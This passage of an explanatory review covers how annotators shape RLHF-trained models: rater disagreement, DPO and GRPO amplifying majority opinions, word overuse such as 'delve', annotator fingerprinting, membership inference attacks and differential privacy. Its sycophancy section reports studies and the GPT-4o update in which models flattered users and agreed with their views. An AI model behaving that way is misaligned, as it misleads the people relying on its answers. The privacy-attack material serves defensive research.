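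The consistency across seven models is also less reassuring than it looks, because all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings in each comparison. If the participants were unusual for their group, every model would be affected. Only 138 participants were Black, and together they gave about 690 ratings of emotional awareness. A useful check would be to train policies on two randomly chosen groups of raters and measure how much the policies differ.

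### Groups and individuals

A few prolific raters are unlikely to explain the differences that Ali and colleagues found. Each participant rated only five answers, so even among the 138 Black participants, each person supplied less than 1 per cent of the group's ratings. In Anthropic's early data, by contrast, a few busy workers could have produced a group's apparent preferences.

A group's average rating is still a poor predictor of its members' individual ratings. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Conservatives often disagreed with each other about the same answer, so a policy trained on their ratings would not reproduce any particular conservative's judgements.

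Orlikowski and colleagues' study supports the same conclusion, because annotators' ID numbers predicted their ratings much better than demographics did. Individuals can differ widely even when group averages differ little, so the experiments on groups provide almost no evidence about whether one person's values would reach a policy.

### Keeping disagreement in the training data

The same study tested what happens when developers settle disagreements between raters before training. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the answers they rated. The team processed the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained policies on the results, and measured how far toxicity fell relative to the untrained model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

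| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did, possibly in part because it left more data to train on. Each answer had about three ratings, which majority voting reduced to one. Discarding every disputed answer left the least data and gave the weakest result.

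The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, though, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and worked almost as well as keeping them all. An average preserves some information about a minority's view. If two people rate an answer 2 for toxicity and one rates it 5, the majority's rating is 2 but the average is 3, so the dissenter's rating still affects how the answer compares with others.

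A finer rating scale also helped, with toxicity falling by 0.242 with five-point ratings and by 0.198 when the team reduced them to agree or disagree and dropped the neutral ones. Both results fit the point that pooling and simplifying labels discards information. They don't show that the policies represented minorities better, because the team measured toxicity, not whose opinions the policies expressed.

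In a final comparison, when the team trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. The reward for GRPO was a fixed conversion of people's ratings into numbers, such as 0.8 when a rater disagreed that an answer was toxic. Ali and colleagues describe no learned reward model that could score answers nobody had rated, so these results don't show how direct preference training compares with using a reward model.

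### Mixing two groups' opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the share of each group's opinions in the training data. They took these opinions from polls that Santurkar and colleagues had collected, not from people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, and kept questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

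For each pair of groups, the team made eleven data mixtures, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0 to 100 per cent in 10-point increments. They trained three base models on each mixture in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the models the answer format, and four continued with DPO, GRPO or both. When training had more than one step, only the last step used the mixture being tested, and the earlier ones used evenly divided opinions.

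Liu and colleagues then counted how often each policy sided with each group. If one group supplied 70 per cent of the opinions and the policy sided with it 85 per cent of the time, the policy had amplified the imbalance by 15 points. The table averages their results over the three models and the three pairs of groups. On this measure, a policy that always sided with the majority would score 25, and one that sided with both groups equally often, whatever the mixture, would score −25.

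| Training route | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions that the training had covered in different words, all five routes amplified the majority's opinions on average. The only exception among the 45 combinations of model, groups and route was a Qwen model trained with DPO last on the education questions. On questions that the training had not covered, the policies still leaned towards the larger group, but by less than its share of the data.

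Part of the amplification comes from the team's counting method, which recorded only each policy's most probable answer to a question. A policy that gave the majority's answer a probability of 0.7 on every question would match a 70/30 mixture exactly, but this method would count it as giving the majority's answer every time. When the team used the full probabilities, amplification shrank for every route, most of all for SFT alone, but remained positive on average. Amplification also mostly disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before they answered.

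Amplification was weakest when GRPO came last, but this result may not carry over to training with a reward model. For each prompt, the team's program drew one group's answer at random, in proportion to the mixture, and rewarded the policy's eight answers for matching it. In a 70/30 mixture, the minority's answer earned the reward 30 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to the same opinions would give the majority's answer the higher score every time. Because GRPO divides scores by their spread, even a slim majority could push the policy steadily towards the majority's answer.

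Liu and colleagues suggest another reason for the weak effect. If all eight answers are the same, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. When GRPO followed DPO, the eight answers were probably often the same, because DPO had made the policies very confident.

### Leanings that come from elsewhere

The same experiments show why a policy's political leaning can be hard to trace to the people who rated it. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a political leaning through SFT and then tried to remove it. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture of opinions removed it. DPO on a balanced mixture left the policies close to their original leaning, and removing a strong leaning took a clear majority of opposing opinions. When they used DPO and then GRPO, four of the eleven starting policies never reached balance with any mixture.

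Demonstrations could have a similar lasting effect. If the people who write example answers lean one way, the policy may keep that lean even after later training on evenly divided preferences. Someone who compared the finished policy with its raters could then wrongly attribute the lean to the raters instead of the demonstration writers.

A leaning can also come from another model. Liu and colleagues had the trained Llama policies answer ordinary questions about maths, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on those answers. The smaller models picked up some of their teacher's leanings, although the training text contained no opinion questions. They learned by imitating text, so the experiment doesn't show whether leanings pass through a reward model's scores, but it gives developers a reason to check the values of any model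 that writes their training data.

### "Delve" and other overused words

The journalist Alex Hern has suggested that annotators preferred words that were normal to them, such as "delve", and that language models learned to use them. Companies such as OpenAI often outsource annotation to countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary. According to Willison (2024), who relays Hern's hypothesis, "delve" was appearing between 10 and 100 times as often on the medical research site PubMed by early 2024 as it had a few years before.

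Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for evidence that trained policies take on their raters' habits. They identified 21 words that had become much more common in PubMed abstracts since 2020 without an obvious scientific reason, and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. They then searched the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different countries, and found no variety of English in which these words were especially common.

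This counts against Hern's explanation, but not decisively. Most of the corpus's national sections contain only about a million words, so a rare word would appear only a few times in each, and the corpus could miss a real difference between countries.

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) uses a natural experiment. A major annotation provider in Nigeria shut down between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so the study compares how close each model's word pairs are to those of Nigerian and US English. The design's weakness is that Meta also replaced the base model and moved from PPO to DPO, so a shift in style between the two versions could have several causes.

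Whether annotators prefer these words is a separate question from whether their location explains the preference. In their first study, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words, and found no significant preference overall. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

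The second study was larger and avoided the best-known words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) first compared the base version of Llama 3.2 3B with the version tuned to follow instructions. Both versions wrote continuations of nearly 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 125 times, against 4.3. Almost all the words that the tuned version used significantly more often than the base version were also more common in its output than in the human authors' text.

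Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90 per cent of them in Africa. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one of which had many more of the words that the tuned model favoured. After excluding careless participants, the researchers had 4,039 choices, 52.4 per cent of which were for the abstract with more of these words.

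They report this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats all the choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20. A second analysis allowed for differences between participants and between abstracts, but it tested whether the preference differed from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50 per cent. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4 per cent is only one and a half standard errors above an even split. The preference may be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

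A preference this small could still matter after training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4 per cent preference gives a score gap of 0.10. With β at 0.1, the value the Llama 3 team used for DPO, the ideal policy would raise the likelihood of the wordier abstract relative to the other by a factor of about 2.6. With β at 0.02, as in InstructGPT, the factor would be about 120.

The pattern is less clear for individual words. "Nuanced" increased the most, to more than 80 times its frequency in the base model, but participants chose the abstract containing it only 46.6 per cent of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out as a sign of AI writing. If so, people recruited after chatbots became familiar are an imperfect substitute for the annotators who trained the models.

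Even a firm result would not have supported the claim about regional English, because the study had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, dialect or the task itself explains the preference. Age could be a factor because annotators tend to be young, and most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived. Annotators hurrying through unfamiliar text might also take formal vocabulary as a sign of quality, wherever they come from.

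### Other explanations for the words

The base model alone is an unlikely cause, since the base version of Llama rarely used the words. Juzek and Ward's first study also found them much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing. In a further test, the base version of Llama 2 predicted ChatGPT's abstracts slightly less well than human ones, while the chat version predicted them clearly better. So something in the later training was probably responsible, but that included demonstrations as well as preference labels.

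Demonstrations are a serious alternative explanation for Llama 3's word choices, because its developers fine-tuned it on model-written answers. Llama 3 could have picked up a word that earlier models overused from those answers, even if the annotators were indifferent to it. Comparing the base and tuned versions can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of DPO.

Language models also overuse words for some of the same ideas in other languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning "emphasise" in 24 of 34 languages. A quirk of Nigerian vocabulary would not obviously produce this. But if most preference labels concern English text, a model might translate the English words it overuses into other languages, so the finding doesn't rule out annotators' influence.

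Models may pick up whole constructions from a different source than single words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) concerns a figure of speech in which a writer replaces a phrase with a stronger one for emphasis. The paper proposes that models overuse it partly because the web contains so much advertising copy and motivational writing, though nobody has measured this. Preference labels could then have strengthened a habit that models learned in pretraining.

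Developers' guidelines could matter too, since annotators told to reward a professional tone may favour formal words. To test directly whether a policy picks up its annotators' regional English, researchers would need to have annotators from several countries label the same answers under the same guidelines, then train a reward model and a policy on each country's labels.

### Agreement with the user

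Sycophancy doesn't have to come from any particular group of annotators, since people with opposite politics can both prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found evidence of sycophancy at each step of the classic pipeline. In Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, annotators were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. When the team used a reward model's scores to select a policy's answers or to train the policy, some forms of sycophancy increased.

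The source of the prompts probably contributed to the preference for answers that agree with the user. Anthropic's annotators wrote their own prompts, so an answer that agreed with the user agreed with the annotator. InstructGPT's contractors also ranked answers to customers' prompts, where they had less reason to reward agreement with the user. Labels from people who write their own prompts may therefore contain more of this preference, although this is an inference that Sharma and colleagues did not test.

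Sharma and colleagues found that the policy was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed as well as the reward model. Human conversation contains many examples of people agreeing with each other, and demonstrations written to sound helpful could add more.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed the same problem in a widely used product. OpenAI partly blamed a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users had also written the prompts, as at Anthropic. New answers have no ratings, so a model presumably had to predict their ratings, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe that step.

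Written guidelines are an unlikely cause, because OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic. Other parts of the update are harder to rule out, including a change to how the model used its memory of past conversations and the addition of more recent data. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial by itself. None of the tests it used to approve a release was dedicated to sycophancy.

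The episode is evidence about a taste that many users share, but it can't show whether any one user's ratings made a difference. OpenAI's account doesn't describe a version of the update without the thumbs-up signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from users' ratings rather than the other changes.

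## Can an individual annotator be recognised, and can that be prevented?

Someone who holds enough labels from one annotator can probably recognise that person's work, especially if the annotator also wrote text. Recognising an annotator from a policy trained through a reward model looks much harder. The main published test scores barely above chance on such policies, and it is designed to detect single preference pairs, not people. Differential privacy can limit what a trained model reveals, but most methods protect one pair at a time, so an annotator who labelled many pairs gets almost no guarantee.

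Annotator fingerprinting means working out which annotator contributed to a set of labels or a trained model, or whether a particular annotator did. It could use the labels, the reward model or the policy. Labels and reward models usually stay inside a company, but anyone can query a released policy.

### Recognising someone from their labels

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to tell apart four annotators who had judged whether one sentence follows from another and written a short explanation of each judgement. From one judgement and its explanation, a classifier identified the right annotator 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. When the researchers averaged 50 annotations by the same person, accuracy rose to 96.4 per cent.

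To get these figures, they first had to remove the influence of the sentences, because explanations of the same sentences resemble each other whoever writes them. Without that step, accuracy on single annotations was 41.9 per cent. Surface features such as length, negation and quotation marks did better, at 50.2 per cent, so part of the signal was writing style. The annotators' labels also differed, and one person chose "neutral" more often than the others. But the classifier used labels and explanations together, so its accuracy doesn't show how well labels alone would identify someone.

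A choice between two answers contains none of the annotator's own writing, so it can help identify them only through their taste. By the earlier calculation, detecting one weak habit takes about 500 choices. Annotators who write their own prompts, as Anthropic's did, or edit answers, as Meta's did, also reveal their writing style. Four annotators are also much easier to tell apart than 40.

Chen and colleagues also trained language models to imitate each annotator. They used DPO, with the target annotator's response as the preferred answer and another annotator's response to the same sentences as the rejected one. This made the imitation more recognisable than supervised fine-tuning alone did. A policy can therefore learn one person's style if it is trained to prefer that person's responses over other people's, which ordinary preference training does not do.

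### A person as a set of weights

Some reward models represent each person's taste explicitly. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe a reward model that measures every answer on a list of shared features and gives each person a weight for each feature. For person h, prompt x and answer y, the score is

r_h(x, y) = w₁ × φ₁(x, y) + w₂ × φ₂(x, y) + … + w_d × φ_d(x, y)

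Each φ is a feature, and each w is that person's weight for it. Suppose the features are brevity and warmth. Answer A measures 0.9 and 0.2 on them, and answer B measures 0.3 and 0.8. Someone with weights of 2 and 1 scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.4, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts they will choose A 65 per cent of the time. Someone with weights of 1 and 2 prefers B by the same margin. In practice the model learns its own features, which may not match any quality people have a word for.

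Training fits the features and everyone's weights together, using labels tagged with annotator IDs. To add a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights, which takes little data. Barreto and colleagues tried this with 10 to 90 answers per new user. With ten answers, their model predicted the choices of two of three new users better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did from the same answers, and it roughly matched them on the third. They also used weights fitted to 30 answers to pick the best of up to 40 candidate responses. For one user, this pick beat an ordinary reward model's pick in 66 per cent of cases, excluding ties.

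These users were simulated by a program that gave each one fixed weights and always chose the answer that scored higher under them. Real people are less consistent, so they would probably need to give more answers. Weights also describe a person's taste but don't identify the person, since many people could have nearly the same ones.

Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) provide evidence from real annotators in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. Their method learns an embedding, a list of numbers, for each annotator's ID, together with either a reward model or a policy trained by a version of DPO. Users without an ID get a generic embedding. Models with these embeddings matched individuals' preferences between text summaries better than ordinary models did.

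Researchers had found similar signals in other kinds of labels. In *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), annotators' embeddings formed clusters that differed in their most common demographic traits. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) describes a model of 5,002 individual annotators and acknowledges that such models raise anonymity concerns.

All of these systems receive annotators' IDs. They show that labels contain a personal signal, but not that an ordinary reward model, which receives no IDs, retains it. A developer who trains a personalised reward model stores a profile of every annotator in it, and anyone who obtained the model would also have the profiles.

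Linking a profile to a name is a further step. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025), which concerns medical data, argues that releasing individual labels under random ID numbers is usually low-risk, because identifying the annotators takes substantial prior knowledge and effort. The paper does not test this experimentally. The argument is weaker for preference data in which annotators wrote prompts about their own lives, and against an employer or data vendor who may already have other labels by the same person.

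### What an ordinary reward model keeps

Pooling annotators' labels can destroy the personal signal completely. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues simulated 120 annotators whose tastes came in opposing pairs. An ordinary reward model trained on all their labels predicted new users' choices no better than chance. The model with individual weights still learned useful features from the same labels with annotator IDs attached.

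Real annotators' differences rarely cancel out so neatly, and the number of people who label each pair matters a great deal. Li and colleagues prove that a reward model which perfectly fits its data matches the split of votes on each pair. If only one person labelled a pair, as was the case for most of OpenAI's comparisons in 2022, such a model therefore reproduces that person's choice.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorise some individual choices. Someone with an annotator's records could exploit this by checking whether a reward model assigns higher confidence to that person's choices than comparable models trained without that person's labels.

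Reward models from different developers are easy to tell apart, but that doesn't identify their annotators. Barreto and colleagues used eight public reward models to score the same pairs of answers, and on about 39 per cent of the training pairs at least three of the eight disagreed with the majority. Different annotators could have caused this, but so could different base models, since Christian and colleagues showed that a base model's values carry over into the scores.

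### Testing a policy for a preference pair

Most research on finished policies concerns membership inference, which tests whether a particular example was in the training data. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) defines it for preference data as an attack in which someone who has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer tries to find out whether a developer used them to train the reward model or the policy.

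Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a test for this called PREMIA. With p and p₀ again standing for an answer's probability under the policy and the reference model, the score for a pair in which annotators preferred A to B is

score = p(A) / p₀(A) − p(B) / p₀(B)

If training left both answers as likely as before, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If it made A three times as likely and B half as likely, the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A high score suggests that the pair was in the training data.

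The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen training pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. They used Stack Exchange questions and answers, where the preferred answer had more user votes, and IMDB film reviews, where the preferred text was more positive. The table gives their results for four of the models.

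| Policy | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Open-llama 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On Stack Exchange, the test recognised nearly all pairs used in DPO and almost none of those used with PPO. The supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral scored 0.55, so most of the 0.93 came from DPO itself. PPO's better privacy did not come with lower quality as measured by the reward model, which scored the PPO policy's answers higher on average (−0.77) than the DPO policy's (−1.04).

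The gap was smaller on IMDB and disappeared for Open-llama. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the task being easy. Within a fifth of one pass through the data, Mistral could already distinguish preferred from rejected reviews more than 90 per cent of the time. A model that learns the general rule so quickly gains little from memorising particular pairs.

PREMIA requires the policy's exact probabilities and a suitable reference model, so it suits open models better than chatbots that return only text. The reference model doesn't have to be an exact match. When the researchers tested 3- and 7-billion-parameter Open-llama policies, each with the other size as its reference, AUROC on Stack Exchange was still 0.86 to 0.88.

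*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* describes a newer experiment that used human preference labels. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B by DPO on a pool of 1,000 of Anthropic's comparisons and stopped after 100 steps, so they could compare pairs the model had used with pairs in the pool that it hadn't reached. A version of PREMIA scored 0.80. When they added artificial pairs that rewarded the model for withholding invented private identifiers, the score fell to between 0.60 and 0.63. The improvement did not hold for every type of pair, and each test included at most 100 training pairs.

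### Why DPO gives more away

Feng and colleagues argue that DPO overfits more than PPO because it fits the fixed answers in the preference data. They distinguish an error R in estimating the reward, an error X from having a limited set of prompts, and an error Y from having a limited set of answers. They then compare each policy's reward with that of the best possible policy. On new data, the shortfall is

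PPO: at most 2R + 2X

DPO: at most 2R + 2X + 2Y

The order reverses on the training data, where the maximum is 2R for DPO and 2R + 2X for PPO. This is the pattern of overfitting, and membership inference works by detecting overfitting.

These formulas are upper limits, so they allow DPO to overfit more than PPO but don't prove that it does. The derivation also leaves out the KL penalty. The researchers prove that the best possible test does at least as well against DPO as against PPO, but only by also assuming that the same threshold separates training pairs from other pairs for every example. The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof, and they agree with Pappu and colleagues' finding that a policy trained through a reward model copies little of that model's training text.

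### From one pair to one person

PREMIA tests whether a single pair was in the training data, but an annotator labels many pairs. Weak evidence from each pair can add up if someone has a list of pairs that the same person labelled. Suppose the scores for training pairs and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and the pairs are independent. Averaging the scores of k pairs then increases the gap between the two groups, relative to the spread, by a factor of √k. An AUROC of 0.52 for one pair would become 0.87 for 500 pairs. For DPO, where the AUROC for one pair is 0.93, five pairs would raise it above 0.999.

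The PPO figure suggests a risk but doesn't reliably measure it, because an AUROC of 0.52 may reflect a slight difference between the two sets of text rather than a trace of training. Averaging would magnify either one. The attacker would also need the person's actual pairs and choices. The test would then confirm that those labels went into the model, which might reveal whom the person had worked for but little else about them.

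*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that tests whether a person's writing was used for fine-tuning, without needing the training examples. The attacker takes fresh samples of the person's writing, such as emails, and checks whether the model assigns them a higher probability than a reference model does. If so, other text by the same person may have been in the fine-tuning data. The attack applies directly to annotators who write demonstrations. A version for preference labels would check whether the policy agrees with an annotator's new choices more than a policy trained without that person's labels does. It would detect stable preferences rather than memorised pairs, but would struggle to distinguish between annotators who share them.

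### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a training method. It requires that adding, removing or changing one unit of data makes little difference to the result. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit, and any set of possible trained models,

P(result from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is an allowance for failure, often 0.00001. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a certain unit was in the data. If δ is ignored, then after seeing the trained model the attacker can be at most 52.5 per cent sure that the unit was there if ε is 0.1, 88 per cent if ε is 2, and 99.97 per cent if ε is 8.

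The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on the unit it protects. If the unit is one preference pair, someone who contributed k pairs has a guarantee of only kε, because the factor e^ε applies once for each pair. An annotator with 500 pairs and an ε of 0.1 per pair gets a guarantee of 50. This allows that person's labels to change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of up to e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee gives almost no protection, although an attack might still fail in practice for other reasons.

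### Adding privacy to the reward model

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, apply differential privacy only while training the reward model. The privacy guarantee also covers the policy, because later calculations can't weaken it unless they use the private data again. Reusing annotators' prompts in reinforcement learning, as Anthropic did, would break that condition.

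Their method keeps a Gemma 2B model frozen and trains only a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. At each training step, it limits how much any one pair can change that layer, then adds random noise. The unit of protection is one pair, including its prompt, both answers and the label.

Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. The reward model agreed with the annotators on 58.9 per cent of new pairs at ε = 0.5 and 59.7 per cent at ε = 2. Two methods that also added noise to the policy's training reached only 52 to 53 per cent, but the researchers measured those using the policy's own probabilities instead of a reward model's scores.

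Even 59.7 per cent is low. Rando and Tramèr's ordinary reward model scored about 74 per cent on the harmlessness part of the same data, though it was much larger. Noise probably explains only some of the difference, because accuracy hardly improved when ε quadrupled. Cho and Sun train only the final layer, which makes privacy easier to achieve, but they suggest that freezing the rest of the model limits what that layer can learn.

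Their theory shows why protecting a person costs so much more than protecting a pair. With n pairs, d features and a KL setting η, the policy's expected shortfall grows roughly as

η × d / n + η × d / (n² × ε²)

The second term is the error added by privacy protection, and it is 1 / (n × ε²) times the first term, the ordinary error. With 32,000 pairs and an ε of 0.5, the added error is about one eight-thousandth of the ordinary error. Giving an annotator with 500 pairs a total guarantee of 0.5 would require an ε of 0.001 for each pair, and the added error would then be about 31 times the ordinary error. These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so they are only rough estimates.

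In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) also protect one pair at a time, but they produce a new dataset that developers can use with any training method. Their program groups the private pairs by the kind of difference people preferred and trains a small private reward model on each group. A language model then answers public prompts, and the reward models choose the preferred and rejected answers. With an ε of 2, DPO on the artificial data gave a Pythia model a win rate of 56.5 per cent, judged by GPT-4o, compared with 37.0 per cent for training on real data. Part of that gain may come from the artificial data having better-written answers.

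### Protecting everything one person contributed

A simple way to protect labels is to flip some of them at random before anyone uses them. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the rule for a single label, which is to keep it with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

With an ε of 1, 73 per cent of labels stay unchanged. But protecting all of a person's labels means dividing ε among them. With 50 labels and a total ε of 3, each label gets 0.06 and stays unchanged only 51.5 per cent of the time, so the data is nearly random.

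Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that under this method the reward model's error can grow as each person contributes more labels, although more data should help. They propose an alternative that treats the whole person as the unit. At each training step, it

1. averages the changes that each sampled person's labels would make to the reward model;
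2. leaves out people whose average lies far from most of the others;
3. combines the remaining averages and adds noise.

Averages over many labels vary less than single labels, so the remaining annotators' averages are close together and a small amount of noise can hide any one annotator.

The researchers tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 people contributing 50 labels each. With an ε of 8, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Gemma model's summaries to those of the supervised fine-tuned model 63 per cent of the time. With an ε of 3, the figure was 39 per cent, so preference training had made the model worse. The model therefore improved only at the ε of 8, which allows an attacker's odds to change by a factor of almost 3,000. The guarantee also covers only labels, because it assumes that prompts and answers are public, so an annotator's own writing would remain exposed.

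An individual annotator is easier to hide when there are more annotators. For the same total number of labels and an ε of 3, Zhang, Lei and colleagues needed about three times as much noise with 50 labels per person as with five. A workforce like Anthropic's in early 2022, where some 20 people produced most of the data, would be close to the worst case.

This method can discard unusual tastes because it leaves out people who are far from the rest, and Gao and Yang's can do so because it drops groups with too few pairs. Some loss is unavoidable, because a model that visibly reflected a taste only one annotator had would reveal that the annotator took part. Limiting how many pairs each person contributes is a simpler precaution that works with any of these methods. With an ε of 0.1 per pair, a cap of 50 pairs would reduce an annotator's total ε from 50 to 5, which is still a weak guarantee.
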